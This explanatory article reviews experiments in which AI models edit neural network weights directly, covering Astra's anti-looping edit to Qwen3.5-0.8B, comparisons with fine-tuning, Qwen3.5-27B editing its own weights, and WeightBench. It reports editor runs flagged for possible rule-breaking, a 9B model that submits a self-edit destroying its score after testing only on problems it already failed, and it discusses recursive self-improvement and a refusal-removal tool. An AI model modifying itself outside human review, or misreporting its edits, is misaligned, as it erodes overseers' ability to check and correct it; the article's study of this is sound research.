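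On an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, FTPO cut the share of looping answers to hard mathematics and programming prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%, and benchmark scores rose. The same method reduced looping from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B, a larger sibling of the model Astra edited. The procedure takes a few hours. jiguack's *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* provides the result of this kind of training for Qwen3.5-9B, whose loops kept it from finishing mathematics answers. The *Jais 3* team applied FTPO to all six of its models, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, using the same objective and optimizer settings.

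FTPO is therefore an established remedy for the looping that Astra worked on. It is less clear how well it would work on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which loops far more often than Liquid AI's model or the 4-billion-weight Qwen did. The fall from 22.9% to 1% also can't be compared directly with the edit's fall from 93.0% to 33.1%, because the models, prompts and definitions of a loop differ.

*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 44.2% on GSM8K and MATH together after a short fine-tuning of all its weights. Running some layers twice, the "loop" in the title, raised the score to 48.3% but took 25% more computing. The edited model averaged 57.6% on GSM8K and MATH-500. That doesn't show that the edit is better, since the fine-tuning had a different purpose and the two tests may have used different token limits or modes. The fine-tuning recipe also matters a lot. The model scored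 only 31.6% when it was trained further on general text before the short fine-tuning.

### Counting the weights

LoRA reduces the cost of fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them:

new W = W + (α / r) × BA

For an MLP output matrix in Qwen3.5-0.8B, W has 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns, according to the dimensions in Qwen's model card. B has 1,024 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 3,584 columns. The constant α sets the size of the addition. The rank r is usually small, so B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. For rank 8, the count is

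8 × (1,024 + 3,584) = 36,864

per matrix, or 73,728 for the two matrices that Astra edited. This is just over half of the 131,072 weights that Astra changed. But once someone multiplies B by A and adds the product to W, nearly every weight in both matrices changes, about 7.3 million in total.

Astra's edit takes far fewer numbers to describe than a fine-tuning update, because each neuron's column of weight changes in a layer is a multiple of the same direction. For example, if the direction is (1, 2) and the amounts for three neurons are 3, 5 and 10, the columns are (3, 6), (5, 10) and (10, 20), so five numbers determine six weight changes. With 1,024 numbers in the direction and 64 neurons, 1,088 numbers determine 65,536 changes.

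Astra's formula calculates the 64 amounts from the original weights, so the edit to each layer requires only the direction (1,024 numbers), the list of neurons (64) and the strength (1), for a total of 1,089 numbers. Two layers require 2,178, about one-sixtieth of the number of weights the edit changes in them.

| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Numbers that define it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
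| Astra's edit | 2,178 | 131,072 |
| LoRA of rank 1, same two matrices | 9,216 | 7,340,032 |
| LoRA of rank 8, same two matrices | 73,728 | 7,340,032 |
| Fine-tuning all of both matrices | 7,340,032 | 7,340,032 |
| Fine-tuning the whole language model | about 752 million | about 752 million |

People usually apply LoRA to many more matrices. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) applies it at rank 16 to the attention and feed-forward matrices of two small Qwen2.5 models. The same setup in Qwen3.5-0.8B would add 5.3 million trainable parameters for the feed-forward matrices alone.

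A rank-1 LoRA on the two matrices Astra edited could reproduce the edit exactly, with the direction as B and the neurons' amounts as A. The best possible LoRA of this kind is therefore at least as good as the edit, although training might not find it. ZhiW's group improved on the edit by keeping Astra's direction and training only the amounts, which is like training A with B fixed. This is good evidence that training can find a better edit to the same matrices, at least when given Astra's direction.

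Changing few weights has some value, mainly because it tends to do less damage to the model's other abilities. Skianis and Likas checked this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, compared with 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million. But the number of weights changed doesn't reliably predict the damage. Two edits of only 4,478 weights made a model worse at other tasks, while a trained rank-1 change to 4.4 million weights hardly affected perplexity.

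### Data, gradients, computing and expertise

Data requirements aren't a strong reason to choose editing over fine-tuning in this case. Astra needed only eight short texts to calculate its direction, but it also had thousands of practice problems with reference answers for finding the fault and testing edits. Reinforcement learning can use the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning also needs solutions, which the original model can write with thinking off, and FTPO needs looping answers, many of which the model produces with thinking on.

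Anyone who can download and overwrite Qwen's weights can also compute gradients from them, so access to gradients is not a reason to choose the edit over fine-tuning. The MIT team banned training to see what Astra could do without it. Someone who only wants a better model has no reason to avoid training, except possibly if their machine can run the model but lacks the memory or software to train it.

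Fine-tuning a model this small requires a modest amount of memory. Training with Adam, a common optimizer, stores four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), or 16 bytes at standard precision. For 752 million weights, that is about 12 gigabytes, plus memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text. The LoRA experiments in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* used 800 GSM8K problems and one 40-gigabyte graphics processor for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights.

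Astra's search also took a lot of computation. If each of the 50 passes had produced 200 answers of 20,000 tokens, Qwen would have generated 200 million tokens. This is a guess, since some passes only processed short texts, but it is close to the upper limit of 315 million tokens for the reinforcement learning of Qwen3-8B. That larger model needs roughly ten times as much computation per token, though, and training also requires computing gradients. The edit also required running Astra, an expensive model, for about 20 hours, whereas FTPO takes only a few hours.

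Once Astra had found the edit, applying it took a few lines of arithmetic. Adding a finished LoRA to the original weights also takes only a few lines, so a fair comparison has to include the work of finding the edit and training the LoRA.

The expertise each method requires is harder to compare. Fine-tuning has standard software and published recipes, but someone still has to choose the examples, the learning rate (the step size in training) and when to stop. In the MIT experiment, humans wrote a prompt and Astra did the rest, including work that Goedecke would expect of a skilled researcher. That saved human effort, but Astra could presumably have done much of the work of fine-tuning too, by writing the training script and choosing the settings. The savings from using an AI system are separate from the savings from editing instead of training.

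### A controlled comparison with sixteen examples

Skianis and Likas tested whether editing can teach a model a task from 16 examples, so that it no longer needs the examples in its prompt. The six tasks were giving antonyms, naming countries' capitals, putting verbs in the past tense, translating into French, doubling a number, and adding 7 to a number. The main model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older relative of the one Astra edited. Without examples it scored 0–3%, usually because it copied the input. With 16 examples in the prompt it averaged 89.3%, so it could already do the tasks when shown how.

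The editors were GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each worked in a Python session without gradients and could run the small model up to 50 times. This budget was tighter than the MIT one because each run covered at most 64 texts and every generated token counted as another run. Each editor had 80 turns, except Gemini, which had 150 in the runs below.

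For comparison, Skianis and Likas fine-tuned the model on the same 16 examples in four ways. They trained all the weights, a LoRA on part of the attention blocks, or a rank-1 change to one MLP output matrix. In the fourth, context distillation, the model without examples learns to imitate its own answers with examples. They repeated each task with three different sets of examples, which makes 18 runs per method:

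| Method | Finished runs | Correct, finished runs | Correct, all runs | Median weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4,358,075 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Training a rank-1 change | 18 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 4,358,143 |
| Context distillation | 18 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 494 million |
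| LoRA | 18 | 87.9% | 87.9% | 22 million |
| Training all weights | 18 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 494 million |

Among finished runs, editing performs about as well as fine-tuning. The editors' small leads could be due to chance, since none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Counting unfinished runs, in which an editor usually ran out of turns, changes the result for Opus. Two of its four unfinished runs left a working edit, but the other two left a model that scored 0%. Fable's average rises when its two unfinished runs are counted, because both resulting models could add 7 almost perfectly. However, one of them had become nearly useless for ordinary text, with a perplexity of 874 instead of 17.

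When Gemini had only 80 turns, it finished one run in six and averaged 32.5% over all of them. Fine-tuning always finished.

Astra was the cheapest editor, averaging $1.15 and nine minutes per run, while Fable averaged $6.94 and 25 minutes. The editors cost about $779 in total over 224 runs. Fine-tuning must have been cheap for these tiny training sets, since all the fine-tuning and evaluation together took roughly 13 hours of GPU time. The MIT run was much larger than any of these runs. It took 158 turns, compared with Astra's average of 16 here, and Qwen's answers were thousands of tokens long instead of a few.

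The edits were also more sensitive to wording than fine-tuning was. The examples had the form "Input: … Output: …". When the test used "Q: … A: …", the score of the models Astra had edited fell from 92.6% to 12.8%, while LoRA still scored 59.6%. Telling Astra in advance about four wordings, including this one, raised the edited models' score on it to 84.7%. On five wordings Astra had not been given, they scored 20.9%, within the range of the fine-tuned models. The MIT edit seems less dependent on wording, since it also improved instruction following without any practice on it.

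### What the editors already knew

Fine-tuning used only the 16 examples as task data, but the editors could also use the many capitals and French words they had already learned. In 34 of the 69 runs that Skianis and Likas examined, an editor typed in extra pairs of its own. Depending on the task and the set of examples, those pairs covered between 0% and 98% of the test questions, which no editor had seen. Astra typed in none, but for one of its "add 7" edits, it used Python to calculate the right answers for all numbers from 0 to 999.

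This makes it hard to tell whether an editor scored well because it was better at turning 16 examples into weights or because it worked with more data. Skianis and Likas tested this in two ways. When they gave the editors' extra pairs to fine-tuning as well, LoRA rose to 90.7%, level with the editors. When they limited the editors to the 16 pairs, Astra fell from 92.6% to 81.0% and Gemini to 85.8%, while the four fine-tuning methods scored 86.5–88.2%. Astra's largest drop was on adding 7, from 100% to 55.1%.

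An editor's knowledge helps if the aim is to get a working model. But fine-tuning can use such knowledge too, because a language model can write training examples as easily as it can write an edit.

Astra's knowledge entered the Qwen experiment through the eight short texts and through what it knew about loops and steering. The edit could hardly contain the test answers, because its 2,178 numbers, mostly averages over texts about repetition, are too few to store solutions to hundreds of problems. A fair fine-tuning comparison should still allow training on texts that Astra writes.

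Editing had its largest lead over fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, with Gemini as the editor and one run per task. The six completed edits averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for a rank-1 update. On the seventh task, rewriting names such as gate_unit as gateUnit, Gemini ran out of turns with a score of 90.9%, while both kinds of fine-tuning scored 100%. Including that task reduces the lead over LoRA from 17 points to 13.

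Most of the edits' lead over LoRA comes from three spelling tasks: counting a word's letters, naming its last letter and turning it into Pig Latin. On the other three completed tasks, the edits averaged 95.8% and LoRA 94.2%. To count letters, Gemini worked out the length of every token in the vocabulary, then wrote the table of lengths and a mechanism for adding them up into the model. This edit changed almost all of the model's 7 billion weights and scored 100%, compared with 52.8% for LoRA. Gemini supplied the rule from its existing knowledge, whereas with LoRA a rule had to be learned from 16 words. Skianis and Likas did not train all the weights of a model this size because that would have needed about 120 gigabytes of memory.

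Two of their other experiments were closer to the MIT one, but neither included fine-tuning for comparison. In the first, Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, the model before its final training stages, for the six word and number tasks. The edits averaged 91.0%, compared with 95.6% for the unedited model with examples in its prompt, and cost about $1 each. In the second, Astra and Gemini received 16 worked GSM8K solutions and edited Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's average score rose from 40.8% to 59.1%, but adding "Let's think step by step" to the unedited model's prompt raised it to 59.0%.

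Skianis and Likas conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". People can often tell what an edit does by reading it, as Syed did with Astra's, but fine-tuning may make millions of small changes that nobody can interpret. This advantage is smaller for edits that change nearly every weight, such as the letter-counting one.

### The missing experiment

None of these results compares Astra's edit with a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B under the same conditions. In a direct test, every method would start from the original model and use the same GSM8K and MATH practice problems. Astra would edit the model under the MIT rules, and fine-tuning would include at least FTPO and supervised training on short correct answers, such as the 7,111 that Syed collected from the original model. A further test could let Astra use either editing or training, to see which it chooses and whether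 the ban on gradients worsens the result.

A shared computing budget, measured in money, would have to cover generating Qwen's answers, running the gradient steps and using Astra. It should also include failed attempts and the search for good training settings. Every resulting model would then be tested on MATH-500, GSM8K and IFEval with the same sampling settings, token limit and grader. Testing with thinking off as well would show whether a method merely repairs thinking mode or improves the model's best score.

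Fine-tuning would probably at least match the edit's 48.1%, because training already improved on the amounts Astra chose and FTPO removes most loops in related models. Its downsides are harder to predict.

Each method would need several complete runs, because both Astra's choices and the randomness in training affect the result. If scores typically vary by *s* points from run to run and each method has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

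s × √(2 / n)

With *s* = 10 and five runs each, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, so the test could reliably detect only a gap of well over 10 points. Twenty runs each would reduce the standard error to 3.2 points, but Astra's 20 runs alone would take about 400 hours if each took as long as the original.

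## Attempts on other models and what they say about AI improving AI

Qwen3.5-0.8B had one fault that spoiled nearly all its long answers, so a single repair could raise its MATH-500 score sixfold. Few models have a fault that lowers their scores so much. How far AI can improve other models by editing their weights therefore depends on how well it does when the fault is smaller, harder to find or absent.

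### Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million weights. Gemma's mathematics score was 6.8%, close to Qwen's 7.9%. Qwen scored low because it seldom finished its answers, whereas Gemma rarely looped and mostly got the problems wrong. According to Maier, Astra's edits raised Gemma's score to 7.7% at most.

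That gain is too small to distinguish from luck. If each score comes from one answer to each of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. With four answers per problem, random sampling alone would still give a standard error of 0.8 points. The 7.7% is also the best result from several edits, so it may overstate the edit's effect.

The Gemma result supports the view that Astra's edit to Qwen removed an obstacle. If Astra could improve a model's mathematics in general by editing weights, it should have made some progress on Gemma, which had plenty of room to improve. The result also makes it less likely that the testing procedure alone produces large gains.

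However, Gemma differs from Qwen in more than looping. It is about a third of the size, comes from another company and has no thinking mode. A model this small may have little mathematical ability for any edit to bring out. A closer control would be Qwen3.5-0.8B with thinking off, which almost never reaches the token limit and scores around 45%. If Astra also failed to improve that, the model's size and maker could not explain the failure. Testing a second small model that loops would also help.

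### A larger model editing itself

Fan and colleagues tried a case where the fault was less obvious and no stronger model did the editing. They had Qwen3.5-27B, which has about thirty times as many weights as the model Astra edited, improve its own mathematics. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it left 33.6% of its answers unfinished. Only 5.6% of all its answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished ones were too long for the limit.

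In each session, the model worked with its original weights and applied its edits to a copy. It had 3,000 practice problems, a Python session without gradients, and 20 forward passes, compared with the 50 in Astra's best run. In one pass, it could compare the original and edited weights on the same problems with the same random seeds. The rules banned some shortcuts, such as changing the output layer or making the model stop thinking early on every problem.

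The model also had help from its instructions, which included the number of practice answers that had run out of tokens, and from a ready-made function in its Python session for weakening a direction. The model still had to find a direction, choose the layers and decide whether its edit worked.

For their main series of sessions, Fan and colleagues held back 300 practice problems. Once the model had settled on an edit, their software tested it on 256 of these, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. They report all eight sessions. On a separate test, the original model scored 57.2%:

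| Session | Edit | Decision | Score on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | raised a memory setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | reversed a direction in the last layer | submitted | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | none kept | withdrew | – |
| 5 | changed the rate of forgetting in 1 layer | withdrew | – |
| 6 | changed the rate of forgetting in 9 layers | withdrew | – |
| 8 | raised the same memory setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | submitted | 63.8% |

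Sessions 2 and 8 produced clear improvements of 4.0 and 6.6 points. Two sessions under an earlier version of these rules ended without a submitted edit. In two others, which had no final check on held-back problems, the model withdrew one edit and submitted another that raised the score to 58.3%. In total, the twelve sessions produced three statistically significant improvements, one of which was tiny.

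Fan and colleagues fixed the test in advance, including the problems, the number of answers and the threshold for significance. The original and edited models each gave eight answers to 490 unseen problems, which makes 3,920 pairs of answers. In session 8, only the edited model was right in 439 pairs and only the original in 182, so the gain was

(439 − 182) / 3,920 = 6.6 percentage points

The test uses the average difference for each problem, because eight answers to the same problem are not independent. If an edit had no effect, each difference would be as likely to favour the original as the edited model. A program therefore randomly flipped the signs of the 490 differences 100,000 times and counted how often the overall average was at least as high as the real one. For sessions 2 and 8, the probability was below 1 in 100,000.

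If the edit that scored 58.3% were useless, it would have had a 3.8% chance of scoring at least that high. But Fan and colleagues tested four edits in this way, and four useless edits would produce at least one result that good about 14% of the time, so the evidence for this edit is weak.

Every session started from the original weights, so session 8 didn't build on session 2, although the paper's abstract suggests steady progress by describing each edit as "improving on the last". Three edits of different quality will come in ascending order by luck one time in six.

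The final check also did little to identify the best edit. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the held-back problems, with a standard error of 1.2, but on the unseen problems one gained 0.5 points and the other 6.6. This may be partly because the check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the limit in the main test.

### What the successful edits changed

The edit from session 2 resembles Astra's. The model found a direction that separated its finished answers from its unfinished ones, then edited the last layer's two output matrices along that direction, with a strength of 5. Their output along the direction is now four times as large as before, with the opposite sign.

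The edit from session 8 is simpler but less familiar. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, Gated DeltaNet keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, which fades a little with each new token. The share that survives one token is

exp(−A × ln(1 + exp(x + b)))

where x depends on the token, and A and b are fixed after training. The model added 0.5 to every b, the "time-step bias". In an invented case with A = 0.1 and x + b = 0, 93.3% of the memory survives each token, and 25% is left after 20 tokens. Adding 0.5 to b lowers these figures to 90.7% and 14%. The model's explanation was that faster forgetting would make its long reasoning less likely to get stuck.

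Both edits let the model finish more often. The share of unfinished answers fell from 33.6% to 28.8% in session 2 and to 26.1% in session 8. Since unfinished answers count as wrong, we can calculate how accurate the finished ones were:

| | Answers finished | Answers correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Session 2 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Session 8 | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

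As with the 0.8B model, the gain came with many more finished answers. The additional answers may be to harder problems, so reasoning may also have improved slightly. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the original model would probably finish some of these answers, so the gain could be smaller.

These sessions extend the Qwen result to a much larger model with a milder fault, and show that the editor doesn't have to be a leading model like Astra. They don't show that the result holds for another model family or a very different kind of fault.

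### Does the ability depend on size?

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to the 2B, 4B and 9B models in the Qwen3.5 family, and none improved itself. About 90% of the 2B model's code runs failed. It never tested itself, and at one point described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model tested its edits 17 times and got every problem wrong each time, but kept adding changes until it withdrew them all. The 9B model added random noise to its last layers. It tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not reveal any damage. It then submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5% to 0%.

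The paper concludes that the ability "emerges with scale". The evidence for a threshold between 9 and 27 billion weights is weak, because each smaller model completed only one session on its own weights, and even the 27B model failed in most of its sessions. If each of the three smaller models had a 25% chance of succeeding in a session, all three would still fail 42% of the time. When the 27B model had the same token limit as the others, it withdrew its edit too.

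The way the models failed is better evidence that size matters. The 27B model measured its internal activations, tested its ideas and usually dropped those that failed, while the smaller models mostly guessed and ignored bad results. Fan and colleagues write that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". Astra's work on Qwen3.5-0.8B was also mostly experiments.

In a second task, each model had to repair a damaged copy of itself without knowing what was wrong. Fan and colleagues had overwritten eight rows of one MLP output matrix in the copy with very large random numbers, which reduced its score to zero. The 27B model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others it checked.

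The model then capped extreme weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others. This raised the copy's score from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping weights only in the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the model found the fault but weakened its repair by also changing the other 19 matrices. On tasks with images, which the model had not used in its search, the repair raised the copy's score from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

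The three smaller models repaired nothing. Each size again had only one session, but this result is harder to attribute to luck because the 27B model identified the right matrix. However, the fault was unusually easy to detect. Checking for extreme weights is standard, and Yao's fixed editing procedure does it without a language model.

### WeightBench

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested five models as editors on a wider range of problems. Their benchmark has 42 tasks in five tracks, with networks from 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The models received these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

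| Track | Tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a network does | 10 | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repair a network | 13 | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognize an impossible edit | 5 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Write a network from scratch | 6 | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
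| Compress a network without data | 8 | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Average of the tracks | 42 | 0.402 | 0.466 | 0.535 | 0.215 | – |

GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt four of the 42 repair tasks, so it has no overall score. On the 38 tasks that every model attempted, it scored 0.568 and Opus scored 0.546.

A repair can lose points even if it works. The formula is

score = G × exp(−2.23 × D) × (1 − 0.1 × u) × (1 − 0.1 × e)

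where G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and D is the loss on other abilities. The remaining terms measure the size of the edit (u) and the use of computing (e), each as a share of what the task allows. For example, suppose an edit achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers performance elsewhere by 10 points. If it uses half of the size allowance and all the computing, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.41.

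The four tasks that GPT-6.1-sol skipped most resemble the Qwen experiment, because they involve reasoning loops. Each takes more than an hour of processor time to run. Opus scored above zero on three of them and Sonnet on one, while Haiku and DeepSeek scored zero on all four. Judging by the averages with and without these tasks, Opus scored about 0.28 on the four together and Sonnet about 0.10. Marasini and colleagues conclude that the models "cannot yet patch language models", and report that none came close to a repair fitted with gradients.

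This doesn't necessarily conflict with Astra's success, because Astra wasn't one of the five models and worked under different rules. Marasini and colleagues wanted to test reasoning about weights, so they strictly limited how often an editor could run the network, and did not allow it at all in the reading tasks. Astra found its strong edit to Qwen through repeated testing, and its runs with smaller budgets produced much weaker edits.

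Running the network also helped Astra in the MIT team's experiment with 9×9 Go. Maier reports that the networks Astra wrote without running them won 26–43% of their games against a trained network of the same size, while those it wrote with 50 forward passes won 70–79%. Astra wrote only one network for each budget, so luck may account for part of the difference.

The WeightBench scores are also lower bounds. An automated audit flagged 11 of the 77 Opus runs and 13 of the 42 DeepSeek runs for possible rule-breaking. These runs count as zero until someone reviews them, which no one has done yet. For half of the tasks, the reference solution uses something the editors didn't have, such as gradients. A good repair exists for these tasks, but it may be impossible to find under the rules.

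The results are still a reason not to generalize from Astra's best run. Current models can do well on small networks but poorly on language models, and their success depends heavily on how much they can test. They are also bad at judging when an edit is impossible. In the impossible-edit track, where an editor has to distinguish a blocked ability from one the network never learned, the Claude models scored about as well as random guessing. An editor with this weakness could waste a long search on a model like Gemma.

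### Will language models replace training?

Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimize weights directly, and contrast this with Adam and other training optimizers. If they mean that language models will largely replace those optimizers, the results don't come close to supporting that prediction.

The edits that improved mathematics in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-27B mostly helped the models finish their answers. They were also very simple. A few thousand numbers define Astra's edit, and the best self-edit adds the same number to one set of values throughout the network. A model still has to get its vocabulary, facts and methods of reasoning from training. Language models can write an ability into a network when a short program can express it, as Gemini did for counting letters. None of these experiments shows an editor doing the same for something as broad as mathematical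 reasoning, and Astra's attempt with Gemma failed.

In a post that Franzen quotes, Takehi also makes a more modest prediction that models may treat weights "like readable, editable code" and repair failures directly. The edits to the two Qwen models and the repair of the damaged copy support this. Such editing isn't reliable yet, since the 27B model found a significant improvement in only three of twelve sessions.

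A low success rate would matter less if tests could identify the good edits with little compute. The final check in the self-editing sessions gave the same result for a nearly useless edit and the best one. Testing on more problems would reduce the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Testing could therefore account for much of the compute used in this kind of repair.

### Goedecke's case for better training

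Goedecke expects AI to speed up AI research by improving training, and thinks direct weight editing will remain an impressive trick. The comparisons in the previous section partly support this, since editing did no better than fine-tuning when both methods had the same data. Syed tests this more directly on Qwen3.5-0.8B, though with a very restricted form of training.

Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on the model's own correct answers. Training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough. At a limit of about 4,000 tokens, this raised the model's MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%, so the choice of weights mattered.

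Under the settings from the MIT experiment, with unfinished answers counted as wrong, the results were:

| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1% |
| Training a small set of weights | 45.6–45.7% |
| The larger trained change at half strength | 46.7% |
| Astra's edit and the half-strength trained change | 62.2% |

Training was far quicker than Astra's 20-hour search, and the trained models scored higher at every token limit up to 16,000. With about 4,000 tokens, one trained model scored 39.5%, compared with 6.7% for Astra's edit. This supports Goedecke's preference for training. But Astra's edit scored higher at the full token limit, and combining it with training beat both while using half as many tokens as the edit alone. Editing can therefore improve a trained model, at least when the training changes so few weights. If the whole model were trained, editing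 might no longer help.

Goedecke's forecast also concerns how AI systems will help researchers, which the Qwen experiment could not test because training loops were banned. An AI system that can use both training and direct weight edits could train a model, look for a remaining fault, and edit the weights only if that works better than more training.

### Could weight editing speed up dangerous progress?

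On the day the MIT post appeared, Maxime Fournes warned that successful weight editing could accelerate dangerous progress, Franzen reports. Fournes is the chief executive of Pause AI, which wants companies to stop developing the most advanced AI until it is proven safe and under democratic control.

For editing to speed up AI development, it would have to give developers improvements they could not get as quickly in other ways. Astra's edit is poor evidence that it can, because Qwen3.5-0.8B is a weak model and a few minutes of training achieved much of the same gain. None of these experiments improved a leading model.

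The more serious possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself and the new version is then better at making further improvements. A model could also improve its successor by writing better training code, so Fan and colleagues go too far when they call self-editing "a necessary step" towards this. Their sessions do not test the recursive part, because the editor always had its original weights. An edited model that finishes more of its own reasoning might be a better editor, but testing that would require letting it run the next session.

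There is also a limit to how much this kind of edit could raise the score. If the 27B model finished every answer and its accuracy on finished answers stayed at 86%, its score would rise to 86%. To score higher, the model would have to get better at mathematics, and none of the self-edits clearly achieves that.

The warning is more convincing when applied to who can modify models. The sessions that produced the largest self-editing gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor, using a model anyone can download. Willison (2026) got another open 27B model to interpret small networks on a laptop. Goedecke compares Astra's method to Heretic, a program people use to stop models from refusing requests. Such misuse doesn't require a language model as editor, but a capable one could help non-experts adapt these methods.

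Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every self-edited model for safety and approve it before use. They point out that each edit is a short program, which a reviewer can read and reverse. But reading the program is not enough to predict its effects. The best self-edit adds 0.5 to a setting in 48 layers, and the 490-problem test measured only how this changed the model's performance in mathematics.
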